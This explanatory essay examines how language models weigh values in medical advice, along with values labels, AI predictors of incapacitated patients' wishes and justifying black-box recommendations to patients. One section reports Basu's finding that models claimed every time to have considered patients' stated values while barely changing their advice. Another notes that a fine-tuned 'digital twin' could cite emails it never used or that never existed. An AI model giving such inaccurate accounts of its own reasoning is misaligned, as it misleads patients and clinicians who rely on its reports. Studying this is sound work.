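The figures also go out of date. In July 2026 the researchers ran the same cases on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. Its share for autonomy was 12.0%, about double GPT-5.2's, and its share for justice was 5.9%, down from 14.2%. The usual recommendation changed in six of the 50 cases, and the new model fell just inside the physicians' range. Developers have since replaced the models in the table, so the table shows how those versions behaved in January 2026 and may not describe what a patient would use now.

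### When the patient says what she wants

Most patients would not mind much what a model favours by default if it adjusted its advice to their stated priorities. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether four models do this, using two cases drawn from the records of Medicaid patients (Americans on low incomes with public health insurance). One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a drug or alcohol problem. To each case, Basu added either one of 12 statements from the patient, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", or a note that the patient had stated no preference. The models gave a recommendation and scored its aggressiveness from 1 (most conservative) to 5.

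| Model | Aggressiveness with no stated preference | Average shift, as a share of the 4-point range | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |

(Four of the 12 statements, such as a wish for a simple plan, had no expected direction.)

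All four models reported every time that they had acknowledged the patient's values, yet their scores moved by only about half a point to one point. Basu calls this a form of misalignment, because the assurance that a model has considered the patient's wishes may hide the fact that its advice barely changed. The same gap appeared in VALUEPRISM, where the models' written answers mentioned about 86% of the relevant values on both sides before making a recommendation that hardly ever varied. (Whether such written reasoning reports what actually produced the answer is a separate matter.)

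The acknowledgement figure is less informative than it seems, because Basu instructed the models to take stated preferences into account and included a true-or-false field in the answer form for whether they had done so. A model would score 100% just by marking that field true every time.

The shifts may also look smaller than they were. A model that starts at 3 can move by at most two points, so its index cannot exceed 0.5, and DeepSeek-R1's 0.27 is more than half of that. Not every statement should change the advice, either. A patient with chest pain doesn't need more aggressive treatment because they say cost doesn't matter. An ideal adviser's index would be well below 1, but nobody knows how far below.

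The study is a pilot that used two cases and ran each combination once. The models scored their own recommendations, so a model could change its advice substantially and still give it a 3, or change the score while barely changing the advice. Basu plans a larger study in which clinicians will judge the recommendations.

He also tried six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions, using only the heart case. Asking it to score each treatment against the patient's priorities, or to state its own default leanings first, raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four of eight to five. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift. None of these effects was large enough to rule out chance. On this evidence, the models adapt their advice to a patient's values only to a degree, and telling them to pay attention to the patient does not reliably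 make them adapt more.

### Choosing between patients

Other studies have asked models to ration care. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models questions that psychologists had already put to members of the public (*Who Gets the Kidney?*). Each question describes two patients who need the one available kidney. In the first set, the patients differ in age, how much they drank before they fell ill and how many people depend on them.

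The models mostly agreed with the public in preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They matched the public less reliably on dependents. The public favoured patients with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured those with fewer, and several models considered dependents only when nothing else differed. About 17% of the public's answers went against the most popular choice. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, between 0.2% and 6.2% of its answers differed from its most common one.

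The models differed more from people when considerations conflicted. People generally put youth ahead of light drinking, but they might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had also had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. On the most contested questions, the models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours they would work after the transplant, and less to how long the patient had waited. Working hours are awkward to reward, and few respondents in the British liver survey would have counted a patient's future contribution to society.

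When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip as a third answer, people often chose it, but the models almost never did. After further training on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, one model, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 77% of those people's later choices, up from 58%. The retrained models also began to choose the coin flip, but more than 60% of their flips were on questions where the person had picked one of the other two answers, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped.

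The questions leave out medical matching and most other factors that real allocation depends on, and the respondents came mainly from rich Western countries. The public's majority view is also not obviously right, since counting dependents penalises people without children. Perhaps the most useful finding is that training on a few thousand decisions noticeably changed a model's priorities. For such training, a developer could use decisions made by patients or by an insurer's claims department.

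*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, August 2026) is a newer audit that tested 11 models on 208 dilemmas about rare diseases. Four of its authors, including Payal Chandak and Kohane, also worked on VALUEPRISM. The models looked much more alike in this audit. When one of the two options served justice, every model chose it in 57% to 70% of cases. Justice can mean several things, and the largest group of these choices favoured equal shares over giving priority to the sickest. The researchers' definition of equal shares covers whether a therapy costing $2 million a year is justifiable when it uses up a disproportionate part of a limited budget, so a family whose child is refused that therapy might not see the decision as equal treatment.

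Zhao and colleagues also report that the models' choices varied with who was making the decision. Among OpenAI's GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that served autonomy were 5.7 times as high when the case named an individual decision-maker as when it named a committee. The researchers call this an authority bias, but they did not test the same case with only the decision-maker changed. Committees mostly appeared in cases about sharing resources, which accounted for 324 of the 357 GPT answers on dilemmas involving justice. The models may therefore have chosen autonomy less often in committee cases because the other option served justice, rather than because a committee was deciding.

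In VALUEPRISM, justice ranked first for only three of 12 models. The two tests used different models, and the rare-disease test asked for a single letter with no explanation, whereas VALUEPRISM asked the model to act as a physician advising her own patient. The rare-disease cases also involved expensive drugs and scarce trial places, which raise questions of justice more often than most medicine does. The values these tests measure in a model depend partly on the test.

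### Labels for a model's values

That is a problem for the labels that Kohane and others want AI tools to carry. The University of Minnesota says the labels are meant to reveal priorities such as cost saving, patient autonomy or aggressive treatment. Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues set out the proposal in *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (2026), a paper from the Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare project. They call the label "Values In the Model" and compare it to the nutrition label on food.

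In one example, a 60-year-old man has back pain. A hospital's system might recommend an MRI scan, which could rule out a rare but serious cause and would also earn the hospital a fee. An insurer's system might recommend physical therapy and waiting. Both recommendations are defensible, and the man would want to know whose system had advised him.

The label would have two parts. In the first, developers would declare any viewpoint they had built in, such as a preference for services that earn fees. The second would report how the system behaved on a library of test cases in which values conflict. Clinicians, patients, insurers, ethicists and others would answer the same cases, and the label would show which group's majority the system tended to match. In a trial case, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses nutritional supplements, and her doctors must decide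 whether to tube-feed her against her will. Among clinicians, 47% chose to respect her refusal and 53% chose to prevent imminent harm. Fourteen language models were also divided.

Someone would have to choose the cases in the library. A label based mostly on cases like Zhao's would describe nearly every model as strongly favouring fair shares, while one based mostly on cases like those in VALUEPRISM would describe several of the same companies' models as strongly favouring the individual patient's medical good. The scheme's proposers want many groups to help validate the cases, which is better than leaving the job to developers. But someone would still have to decide which cases to write, and a hospital association and a patients' charity would probably start with different ones. According to Basu, the proposers accept that no existing organisation has the right mix of expertise to run the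 scheme.

The choice of reference group matters as much. In an earlier experiment described in Harvard Magazine, Kohane acted as a "one-person expert panel" and compared three models' decisions about which of two patients to see first with his own. A label based on that experiment would have shown patients how closely each model's decisions matched those of one Harvard professor. Gemini's decisions matched his most closely. When he gave the models examples of clinical decisions as guidance, GPT-4's decisions moved closer to his and Claude's moved further away.

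A label would also need frequent updating. GPT-5.6 Sol shows how soon a figure can go out of date, and the test cases would need replacing too, because developers' training data would eventually include them. GPT-5.2 scored its own advice at 4 for Basu's heart patient and 3 for his cancer patient, so Basu argues that labels should give separate figures for each field of medicine. With only one case in each field, though, the difference might come from the two patients. The boy's family would have learned very little from a label on GPT-4, because the letters they might have received depended on instructions added afterwards. To inform them, the declared part of the label would have to cover the finished product, and someone would have to check that the declaration was true.

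### One model for everyone

Suppose a hospital network sees 1,000 patients with a dilemma that divides its doctors 55 to 45. If patients see doctors at random, about 550 will get one recommendation and 450 the other. If every doctor follows the same language model, nearly all 1,000 will get the same recommendation. Chandak and colleagues call this a "deployment monoculture". A patient who disagrees with a doctor can ask for a second opinion, but the second doctor may be using the same model.

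The main evidence against the worry is that the models differ from one another. Chandak and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of value profiles on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average was 0.100 between models and 0.114 between physicians, a difference that chance could easily produce. They add that this result does not prove the two groups are equally diverse.

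The choices themselves are less reassuring, because the models agreed with each other more often than the physicians did. Any two models picked the same option in 60% to 92% of the cases, compared with 38% to 82% for any two physicians. Part of that gap may be noise, because each model's choice was the majority of ten answers, while each physician answered only once and could have made a slip. But the similarity still matters, because patients receive recommendations, not value profiles. The models also all leaned the same way on autonomy. In Zhao's test, the choice of model made almost no difference to which value won.

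Diversity between models also does little to help a patient whose hospital has bought only one. It would help if hospitals bought different models and patients could choose between hospitals, or if patients consulted their own model at home.

Disagreement among doctors is not valuable in itself, though. A patient who gets chemotherapy because of which oncologist she happened to see has not had her values respected. Chandak and colleagues cite research that found doctors' beliefs about treatment to be the strongest predictor of regional differences in American health spending, ahead of patients' preferences. A single model that followed each patient's wishes closely would be better than care that depends on the doctor's beliefs. The models Basu tested shifted their advice toward the patient's wishes more often than not, but not far, and a uniform default matters most when patients can shift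 it only a little.

Chandak and colleagues discuss showing clinicians the advice of several models with different profiles, as a jury. Using a jury would cost more and take longer, and someone would have to choose the models and decide whether some should count more than others. In a jury of the 12 models they tested, the models would differ on beneficence and justice, but all of them would give autonomy less weight than the physicians did.

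## Predicting the choices of patients who cannot speak for themselves

A model can adapt its advice to a patient's values only if somebody supplies those values, which many patients cannot do. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked the capacity to decide when key decisions were due. Few people write advance directives (instructions about future treatment), and many directives do not fit the situation that arises. A surrogate, usually a close relative, then has to decide.

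In many countries, surrogates are supposed to use substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that this standard combines a question about what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances with an ethical claim that doctors should act on the answer. Patient preference predictors are clinical models meant to answer that question.

### How often relatives are right

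Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies. The studies put 151 hypothetical scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, with recovery unlikely. Patients said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The surrogates' predictions were correct about 68% of the time.

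Surrogates whom the patients had chosen predicted their wishes no more accurately than next of kin did, and in several studies doctors were less accurate. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy overall, although *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, includes a 1994 study in which such discussions were associated with much better predictions. The median accuracy across the studies in that review was 71%.

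Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. Otherwise, it predicted that the patient would refuse. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

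That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule can score well by always siding with the majority. In one survey, 75% of American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Suppose 100 people are in such a coma, and relatives are right 68% of the time about those who would refuse treatment and those who would want it:

| | Rule that predicts "no" for everyone | Relatives |
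|---|---|---|
| Right about the 75 who would refuse | 75 | 51 |
| Right about the 25 who would want treatment | 0 | 17 |
| Right overall | 75 | 68 |

The rule is more accurate, but following it would withhold treatment from all 25 people who wanted it. Overall accuracy gives equal weight to a mistaken "no" and a mistaken "yes", as does a 50% threshold in cancer screening.

### Two ways to predict a decision about resuscitation

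George, an invented patient, is a 78-year-old retired bus driver. A severe stroke has left him unable to communicate, and his heart is failing. His doctors must decide whether to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if his heart stops. He left no advance directive. His daughter Helen thinks he would want CPR, but his son thinks he would refuse it.

Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a predictor in 2014 that would work from the choices of similar people:

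1. Researchers survey a large, representative sample. Respondents give their age, sex, education, religion and other details, and say what they would want in various medical situations.
2. Statisticians work out which characteristics go with which choices.
3. George's doctor enters his characteristics and condition.
4. The predictor estimates that, say, 65% of people like George would refuse CPR.

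Funer and Hempeler describe three uses that Rid and Wendler considered for such a figure. It could inform the family's discussion with the doctor. It could be a weak default, which doctors follow unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default, which they follow unless there are compelling reasons to think it conflicts with the patient's values. Helen could stop a weak default by objecting, but to overturn a strong one she would need good evidence that it conflicts with her father's values.

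Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose a language model adapted to the individual patient, which they call a "digital psychological twin". (Rid and Wendler are among the co-authors.) For George it would work like this:

1. With his earlier permission, or failing that his surrogate's, developers collect his emails, social media posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. They could add questionnaires he had filled in, or his children's answers about what he would want.
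2. They fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on this material so that its output reflects how George wrote and what he said. Running the medical records through training more times than his shopping history gives the records more influence.
3. The doctor describes the stroke and the likely results of CPR, and asks what George would choose.
4. The model predicts his choice and, ideally, how certain he would be. It might also predict how he would want the decision made, for example whether he would rather leave it to his children.

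If George is among the 35% who would want CPR, his own words might show it, but his age and education would suggest he wouldn't.

### What the tests counted as correct

No hospital had deployed an AI surrogate by October 2025, though one researcher was preparing a pilot in the United States, according to Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* *Patient preference predictors revisited* attributes the lack of clinical use to designs that reduce a patient to a few general preferences and ignore the setting, the timing and the people involved. For example, a man might want CPR on the first night after a stroke even if he would refuse it a month later, when the damage is clear.

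In the most direct test so far, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want CPR (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*). One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added personal preferences and values. They repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted the participants' choices more accurately than their partners did.

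Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode about the study, puts the partners' accuracy at around 58%. About 800 participants had partners in the study, and many of the partners answered that they did not know. The models' lead is therefore partly due to the partners' unusually low accuracy, since the models' 70.6% is only slightly above the 68% in the older review. The podcast also reports that demographics such as age and sex were the strongest predictors, ahead of people's stated values. This counts against the hope that personal information will make the main difference.

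Replying to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) treat the Swiss result as early support for their proposal. But the Swiss models learned from answers to fixed survey questions, not from anyone's emails or records. Earp and colleagues had not yet finished and formally tested a prototype of their own.

The Swiss study counted a prediction as correct if it matched the participant's survey answer. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) found in the same survey that people who overestimated CPR survival rates were more likely to want CPR. A predictor that matched every answer would therefore reproduce choices that some people might have changed if they had known the odds.

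Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which an AI interviewed 1,052 people about their lives for two hours each. Language models given the interviews predicted the participants' answers to a social survey about 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but surrogate accuracy is the share of choices predicted correctly, while the study's figure is relative to the participants' own consistency. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, the models would have been right about 68% of the time (0.85 × 80%).

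Other tests of language models used simulated patients:

- *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. The correct answers were the synthetic patients' choices between treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost.
- Nolan and colleagues, in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, had three experts score a model's advice in 50 scenarios. The advice averaged 3.58 out of 5 for reflecting the patient's values. The scenarios already stated those values, so the model had to apply them and did not have to infer them.

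Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, say that language models predict average choices with about 70% accuracy, but that it remains unclear whether they can predict how individuals differ, as George's family would need them to.

No test can fully settle what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. He cannot answer now, and if he recovers, the illness may have changed his mind. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity and comparing predictions of their choices with what they say shortly before they lose it and, where possible, after they recover.

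### Whether a prediction respects the patient

Some philosophers object that even an accurate prediction would not respect George's autonomy if it relied on facts that were never his reasons, such as other men's refusals. The personalised predictor partly meets this objection by using his own words. Critics reply that a machine still cannot appreciate why he held his views, but Earp and colleagues think it is a double standard to require this. If Helen had heard her father say he would refuse CPR, doctors would take her word for it even if she had never understood why. That seems right, although Helen could also tell them when he said it and whether he was joking.

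Funer and Hempeler object that a preference is different from a decision. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who hold that an advance directive is an act of choice as well as evidence of one. Similarly, a will transfers a house, but a good guess about who the owner would have wanted to have it does not. Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when a patient has left no instructions, but they want at least as much effort to go into helping people write directives. Earp and colleagues agree that explicit instructions come first, but answer that decades of encouraging people to write them have had little success. They cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals.

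Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor fails even when there is no directive. If George's messages show what he wanted, his family should read them. If they do not, the model will fall back on patterns from its original training and present a guess based on other people's views as if it were based on his. (Those patterns include the default values that tests of language models have found.) Her argument may underestimate the possibility that hundreds of small remarks could jointly reveal a preference that no single message states. Earp and colleagues hope for something like this, but none of these tests shows that a fine-tuned model can do it.

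A patient's past writing can also mislead the model. Marchegiani imagines a woman who spent most of her life in a church that condemned withdrawing life support, and who recently told a close friend she was having doubts. The old view appears far more often in her messages, so the model would probably repeat it. Earp and colleagues would let developers give some sources more weight and let patients exclude old posts. That would not help, because the woman was still repeating the old view to her family when she confided in her friend. Both statements are recent and private, and someone would have to decide which was sincere.

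*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care. Such changes can leave a model's information out of date, but they can do the same to directives and relatives' memories. Earp and colleagues point out that a model might have more recent information than a son who has not visited for a year.

### What counts as a preference

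Developers also have to decide what the model should predict. Suppose a patient would have refused an injection because of a morbid fear of needles. Earp and colleagues think the predictor should ignore the fear and predict the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values. Many people would agree about needles, but the same reasoning could let a developer dismiss other refusals as irrational. The Swiss study is also weaker evidence for this kind of predictor, because it checked predictions against what people said they would choose, whatever their reasons.

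Mistrust of doctors makes patients' wishes harder to predict. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and attributes this to both historical mistrust and cultural differences. A patient may decline such an order because she wants CPR, or because she fears that doctors will neglect her once she has signed it. If developers treat the missing order as a wish for CPR, the model may predict aggressive treatment for patients who declined out of fear, but adjusting for mistrust means overruling what those patients chose.

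### How a prediction might steer the family

A family under strain may find it hard to resist a definite answer, especially one in the patient's writing style. Critics also worry that relatives who disagree will feel they have to prove the model wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to use the model unless the patient had asked for it, and that relatives already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors. They add that disagreeing with the model could reveal a relative's other motives, such as money or grief. Helen might find that helpful or feel accused.

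*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions. Of these, 21 supported the idea of predictors, but a common view was that surrogates should control how they are used. Interviewees also worried that predictors might be biased against minority groups or help to deny patients expensive care. The other five would not use one, because they decided by the patient's best interests and not by what the patient would have chosen. (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictors for best-interest decisions as well.)

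Patients and their surrogates may want different things. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often do not know patients' preferences.

### When the family asks why the model said no

Suppose the model predicts that George would refuse CPR, and Helen asks why. If the model is based on surveys, the doctor can tell her that 65% of people like her father would refuse, and which of his characteristics affected the estimate most. That would be an honest account of how the model reached its answer, but it describes other people, and Helen could reasonably ask how anyone knows that her father is not among the 35%.

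A personalised language model could offer reasons that sound much more relevant. Earp and colleagues imagine one citing a 1990 email in which a man writes that a friend's father cannot communicate after a stroke, and that he himself would never want to be kept alive like that. Helen and her brother could discuss what such an email meant. But according to Marchegiani, fine-tuning spreads the patient's words across the model's parameters, and no current method can reliably trace an answer to a particular message. The model could cite an email that had no effect on its prediction, or one that George never wrote.

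Helen could at least search her father's account for the email. If she found it, it would be evidence about him whether or not it had influenced the model, and it could help justify the decision in a way the prediction alone could not.

Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever that would search a patient's messages and records and show families the relevant statements. It would quote each statement with its date and source, under headings for and against treatment, without giving a verdict. Families would see more of the patient's private life, possibly including an affair or things friends had said in confidence, and they might still be undecided after reading everything.

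The retriever would also have to classify each statement as evidence for or against wanting life-sustaining treatment. Marchegiani's sample output lists signing up as an organ donor as a sign that a patient may not have wanted such treatment, and "My faith is a big part of who I am" as a sign that she may have. But many organ donors would want doctors to try everything first, and some religious people would refuse a ventilator.

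## Explaining a model and justifying a treatment: the case of Alice

Helen could treat her father's email as a reason to withhold CPR whether or not it had influenced the model's prediction. For patients who can speak for themselves, too, the reasons that support a recommendation may differ from what produced it. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) explore this difference through an invented patient called Alice in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*.

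Alice has advanced cancer, and her doctors give her months to live. She wants to live to see her granddaughter born in six months. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy would suit her better than palliative care. But a black-box model trained to maximise QALYs recommends palliative care, and he cannot tell her why. Studies have shown that the model's recommendations lead to better results on average than doctors' unaided judgement, so Bob sets his own view aside and recommends palliative care.

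Real doctors may come under pressure to do the same. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch expect AI systems to become more accurate than doctors. Doctors would then, at least on the face of it, have a professional obligation to follow the systems' advice. Bjerring and Busch think this would damage patient-centred care, because a doctor who cannot understand how a system reached its advice has little to share with the patient when they deliberate together.

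### The argument

Muralidharan and colleagues think Bob has wronged Alice even if the model is as reliable as he believes. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A treatment decision should fit the patient's values. Hal and Sal, two more invented patients, each have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give each of them another six months, with a great deal of suffering. Sal's daughter will give birth in six months, while Hal has settled his affairs and is not waiting for anything. Chemotherapy would benefit Sal but not Hal, although they are equally ill.
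2. The patient should be able to see that the decision fits her values. Otherwise the doctor has taken over a decision that belongs to her.
3. Knowing what a model maximises does not show her this.
4. Knowing how the model computed its answer does not show her this either.
5. So what Alice needs is a justification, and a more transparent model would not necessarily give her one.

Alice knows that the model maximises QALYs, but she cannot simply compare that aim with her own, as the invented figures below show. In this example, palliative care would give her four months at a quality weight of 0.75, or 3.0 quality-adjusted months.

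| If chemotherapy would be... | Quality-adjusted months with chemotherapy | Would Alice see the birth? |
|---|---|---|
| Bearable and long enough | 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 | Yes |
| Bearable but too short | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | No |
| Long enough but very harsh | 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 | Yes, in severe pain |

The model recommends palliative care in all three cases, because 3.0 is always the higher total. If chemotherapy would be bearable and keep Alice alive until the birth, she should reject that advice. If she would go through chemotherapy and still miss the birth, she should accept it. If chemotherapy would be very harsh, she might find that her wish to be there depended on being able to stand the pain. Bob can tell her only that the model recommends palliative care, so she can't tell from this which case is hers.

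Bob therefore has no good rule for using the model. If he follows it only when its aim matches the patient's, he will never follow it for Alice, whose aim differs from the model's in every row, even though the model is right in at least one of them. If he always ignores it, he wastes a tool that might have detected something he missed.

### Three kinds of justification

Bob could truthfully say that he has good grounds for relying on the model. Muralidharan and colleagues call this epistemic justification, which a belief has when it is well supported or comes from a reliable source. The model's record may justify Bob's belief that palliative care would give Alice the most QALYs.

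Normative justification concerns whether a decision meets the right standard. For Alice, that standard is her own values, and a treatment is justified to the degree that it fits them. If no available treatment fits them well, the one that fits best is acceptable.

Interpersonal justification means giving someone reasons she can follow. The reasons need not be new to her. Alice already knows she wants to see the birth, and she may already know what chemotherapy is like. Bob would show her how those two facts bear on the choice.

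To show that the first two kinds of justification are not enough, Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a doctor who recommends a treatment without any discussion. He asks the patient to take his word that this option is best for her, because he has known her for thirty years. He is right about what she cares about, and she has good reason to believe him, so the treatment has normative justification and she has epistemic justification. But the doctor has acted as though the decision were his.

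The example depends on the doctor not offering to discuss the choice. If the patient had said "You know me, you choose", she would have made her own decision, and few people would call the doctor paternalistic for accepting it. The argument therefore supports a right to reasons, which patients can waive. By the same argument, Alice still lacks reasons when Bob cites the studies. Even if they had tested the model on thousands of patients who each wanted to reach a particular date, she would only know that she could trust it.

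*Ethics of AI in Medicine* compares clinical models to hammers, because nobody asks how a hammer works, only whether the person using it did a good job. The comparison supports the claim that Alice does not need to know how the model works. But she can't see for herself whether palliative care is right for her, as she could see whether a nail has gone in straight.

### Telling the model about the birth

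McDougall's value-flexible model would rank the treatments according to what Alice said she wanted. Muralidharan and colleagues agree that this would help but doubt that it would be enough. A form covering every event and preference that might matter would be too long to fill in at a clinic, and a short form with standard categories would miss people with unusual values. Answers also go out of date. A patient might refuse six more months of suffering, then change her mind when she learns that her daughter is pregnant.

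This objection is strongest against forms. Alice could tell a language model about the birth in one sentence, without needing a box for grandchildren. But the models Basu tested changed their advice only slightly in response to such sentences, although their output included statements that they had taken the information into account.

That result points to a better objection. Suppose a value-flexible black box took full account of the birth and still recommended palliative care. Alice would not know whether it had predicted that chemotherapy would not keep her alive long enough or had given her wish too little weight. An on-screen message saying it had considered her values would put her in the same position as the patient whose doctor has known her for thirty years.

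### What Alice would learn from different systems

An interpretable model might use a points system. Suppose it gives 4 points for cancer in the liver, 3 for recent weight loss and 2 for being over 70, and recommends palliative care at 8 points or more. Alice has 9. She can check the addition and see that without the weight loss she would have scored 6 and the model would have recommended chemotherapy. She still doesn't know how long chemotherapy would keep her alive or how it would make her feel.

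Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that interpretable models are unlikely to help patients decide whether to accept a recommendation. That is true of this points system, but the problem is its output. PREDICT Breast is also fairly easy to interpret, and it gives a woman her chance of survival with and without chemotherapy, which she can weigh against her own priorities.

If the model is a black box, Bob could use a post-hoc explanation such as LIME, a program that builds a simple equation to imitate the black box for Alice and patients very like her. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, compare this to approximating a curve with a straight line, which can match the curve at one point but not everywhere. A patient unlike Alice would need a different equation. LIME might show that Alice's weight loss influenced the model's output most. Muralidharan and colleagues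 assume for the sake of argument that such explanations are accurate, and still think Alice would learn only which facts influenced the output.

They propose a third kind of system, which they call Justifiable AI. It is hypothetical, and for Alice it would work like this:

1. The black box, which has no information about the birth, recommends palliative care.
2. A language model takes that recommendation, Alice's records, general medical knowledge about the treatments and a rough outline of her preferences. It writes one or more arguments for the recommendation. In this case it writes that chemotherapy would extend her life by only six months and would moderately reduce its quality.
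3. Bob checks that the argument fits her case and current medical knowledge.
4. Alice checks whether she shares the values behind it. She does not, because six months is all she wants and she will put up with moderate discomfort to get it. Bob sees that her reply defeats the argument, and she has chemotherapy.

The argument in step 2 shows Alice what she would have to value for the advice to be right. She can compare this with her own values, so the language model does not need a complete account of them.

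| System | What Alice learns | What she still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Black box alone | It recommends palliative care and usually maximises QALYs | Whether the advice fits her |
| Points system | How her details add up to 9 | What each treatment would do for her |
| Accurate post-hoc explanation | Her weight loss counted most | Why weight loss should matter to her choice |
| Justifiable AI | The advice suits someone who would not trade comfort for six months | Whether the black box had a different basis for it |

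*Three Observations about Justifying AI*, by Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, describes the nearest existing system, which identifies birds. One algorithm classifies a picture as a Western Grebe, and another then writes a justification for that answer. The justification may cite features that did not lead the first algorithm to its answer. That hardly matters to a birdwatcher who can look at the picture and see whether the features are there.

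Muralidharan and colleagues use Hal to argue that an accurate explanation can even do harm. In this version of his story, LIME shows that the black box recommended palliative care largely because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate in the training data with judgements that palliative care was best. Hal thinks this is absurd, rejects the advice and has chemotherapy, which makes him worse off. With a Justifiable AI, Hal would instead have learned that chemotherapy causes tiredness, nausea, mouth sores and loss of appetite. He loves food and would not want to spend his last months like that, so he would have accepted the same advice for a good reason.

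### Reasons the model never used

This will sound like rationalisation to many people, since the language model starts from a conclusion and looks for arguments to support it. Babic and colleagues reply by distinguishing motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects that he has an infection and knows the blood service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

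Babic and colleagues compare justification to the work of an appeal court. An appeal judge assesses whether the trial judge's stated reasons support the ruling, without trying to find out whether he privately favours the police. They argue that people can likewise assess whether a model's decision is justified without knowing what produced it.

The comparison is less reassuring when applied to Justifiable AI. A trial judge writes his own opinion and has to stand by it in later cases. The language model is more like a clerk who knows the verdict and has to write an opinion for it without having spoken to the judge. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) illustrates the trouble this can cause with a manager who rejects a plan to improve his organisation's technology because he fears for his own role, but says there is no money for it. The justification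 is good, because there really is no money. But he would still say no if the money turned up, so anyone who raised it on the strength of his stated reason would have wasted their time.

The consequences for Alice could be much worse. Suppose chemotherapy would not keep her alive until the birth. Her blood results are typical of patients who die within five months despite treatment, and the black box recommends palliative care largely because of them. The language model, drawing on general knowledge about chemotherapy, writes that the treatment would give her another six months with moderate discomfort. Bob finds nothing wrong with this, because it is true of most patients. Alice has a good reason to reject the argument, but her reason does not address the facts behind the recommendation. She has chemotherapy and dies before the birth.

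An accurate explanation might have prevented this. If Bob had known that the blood results were decisive, he could have asked what they meant for her survival. Hatherley and colleagues argue that even approximate explanations can give doctors evidence to justify decisions they make with AI, though how accurate such explanations are in practice is a separate matter. So it seems too strong to claim that a model's workings are irrelevant to the patient. That claim holds for Hal only because badminton had no bearing on how chemotherapy would affect him.

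A reason the model never used can still justify a treatment if its facts are true of the patient and she shares the values it relies on. It becomes a rationalisation when someone presents it as the model's finding or treats the model's good record as support for it. The studies that impressed Bob tested the recommendations, not whether a language model's arguments for them are sound.

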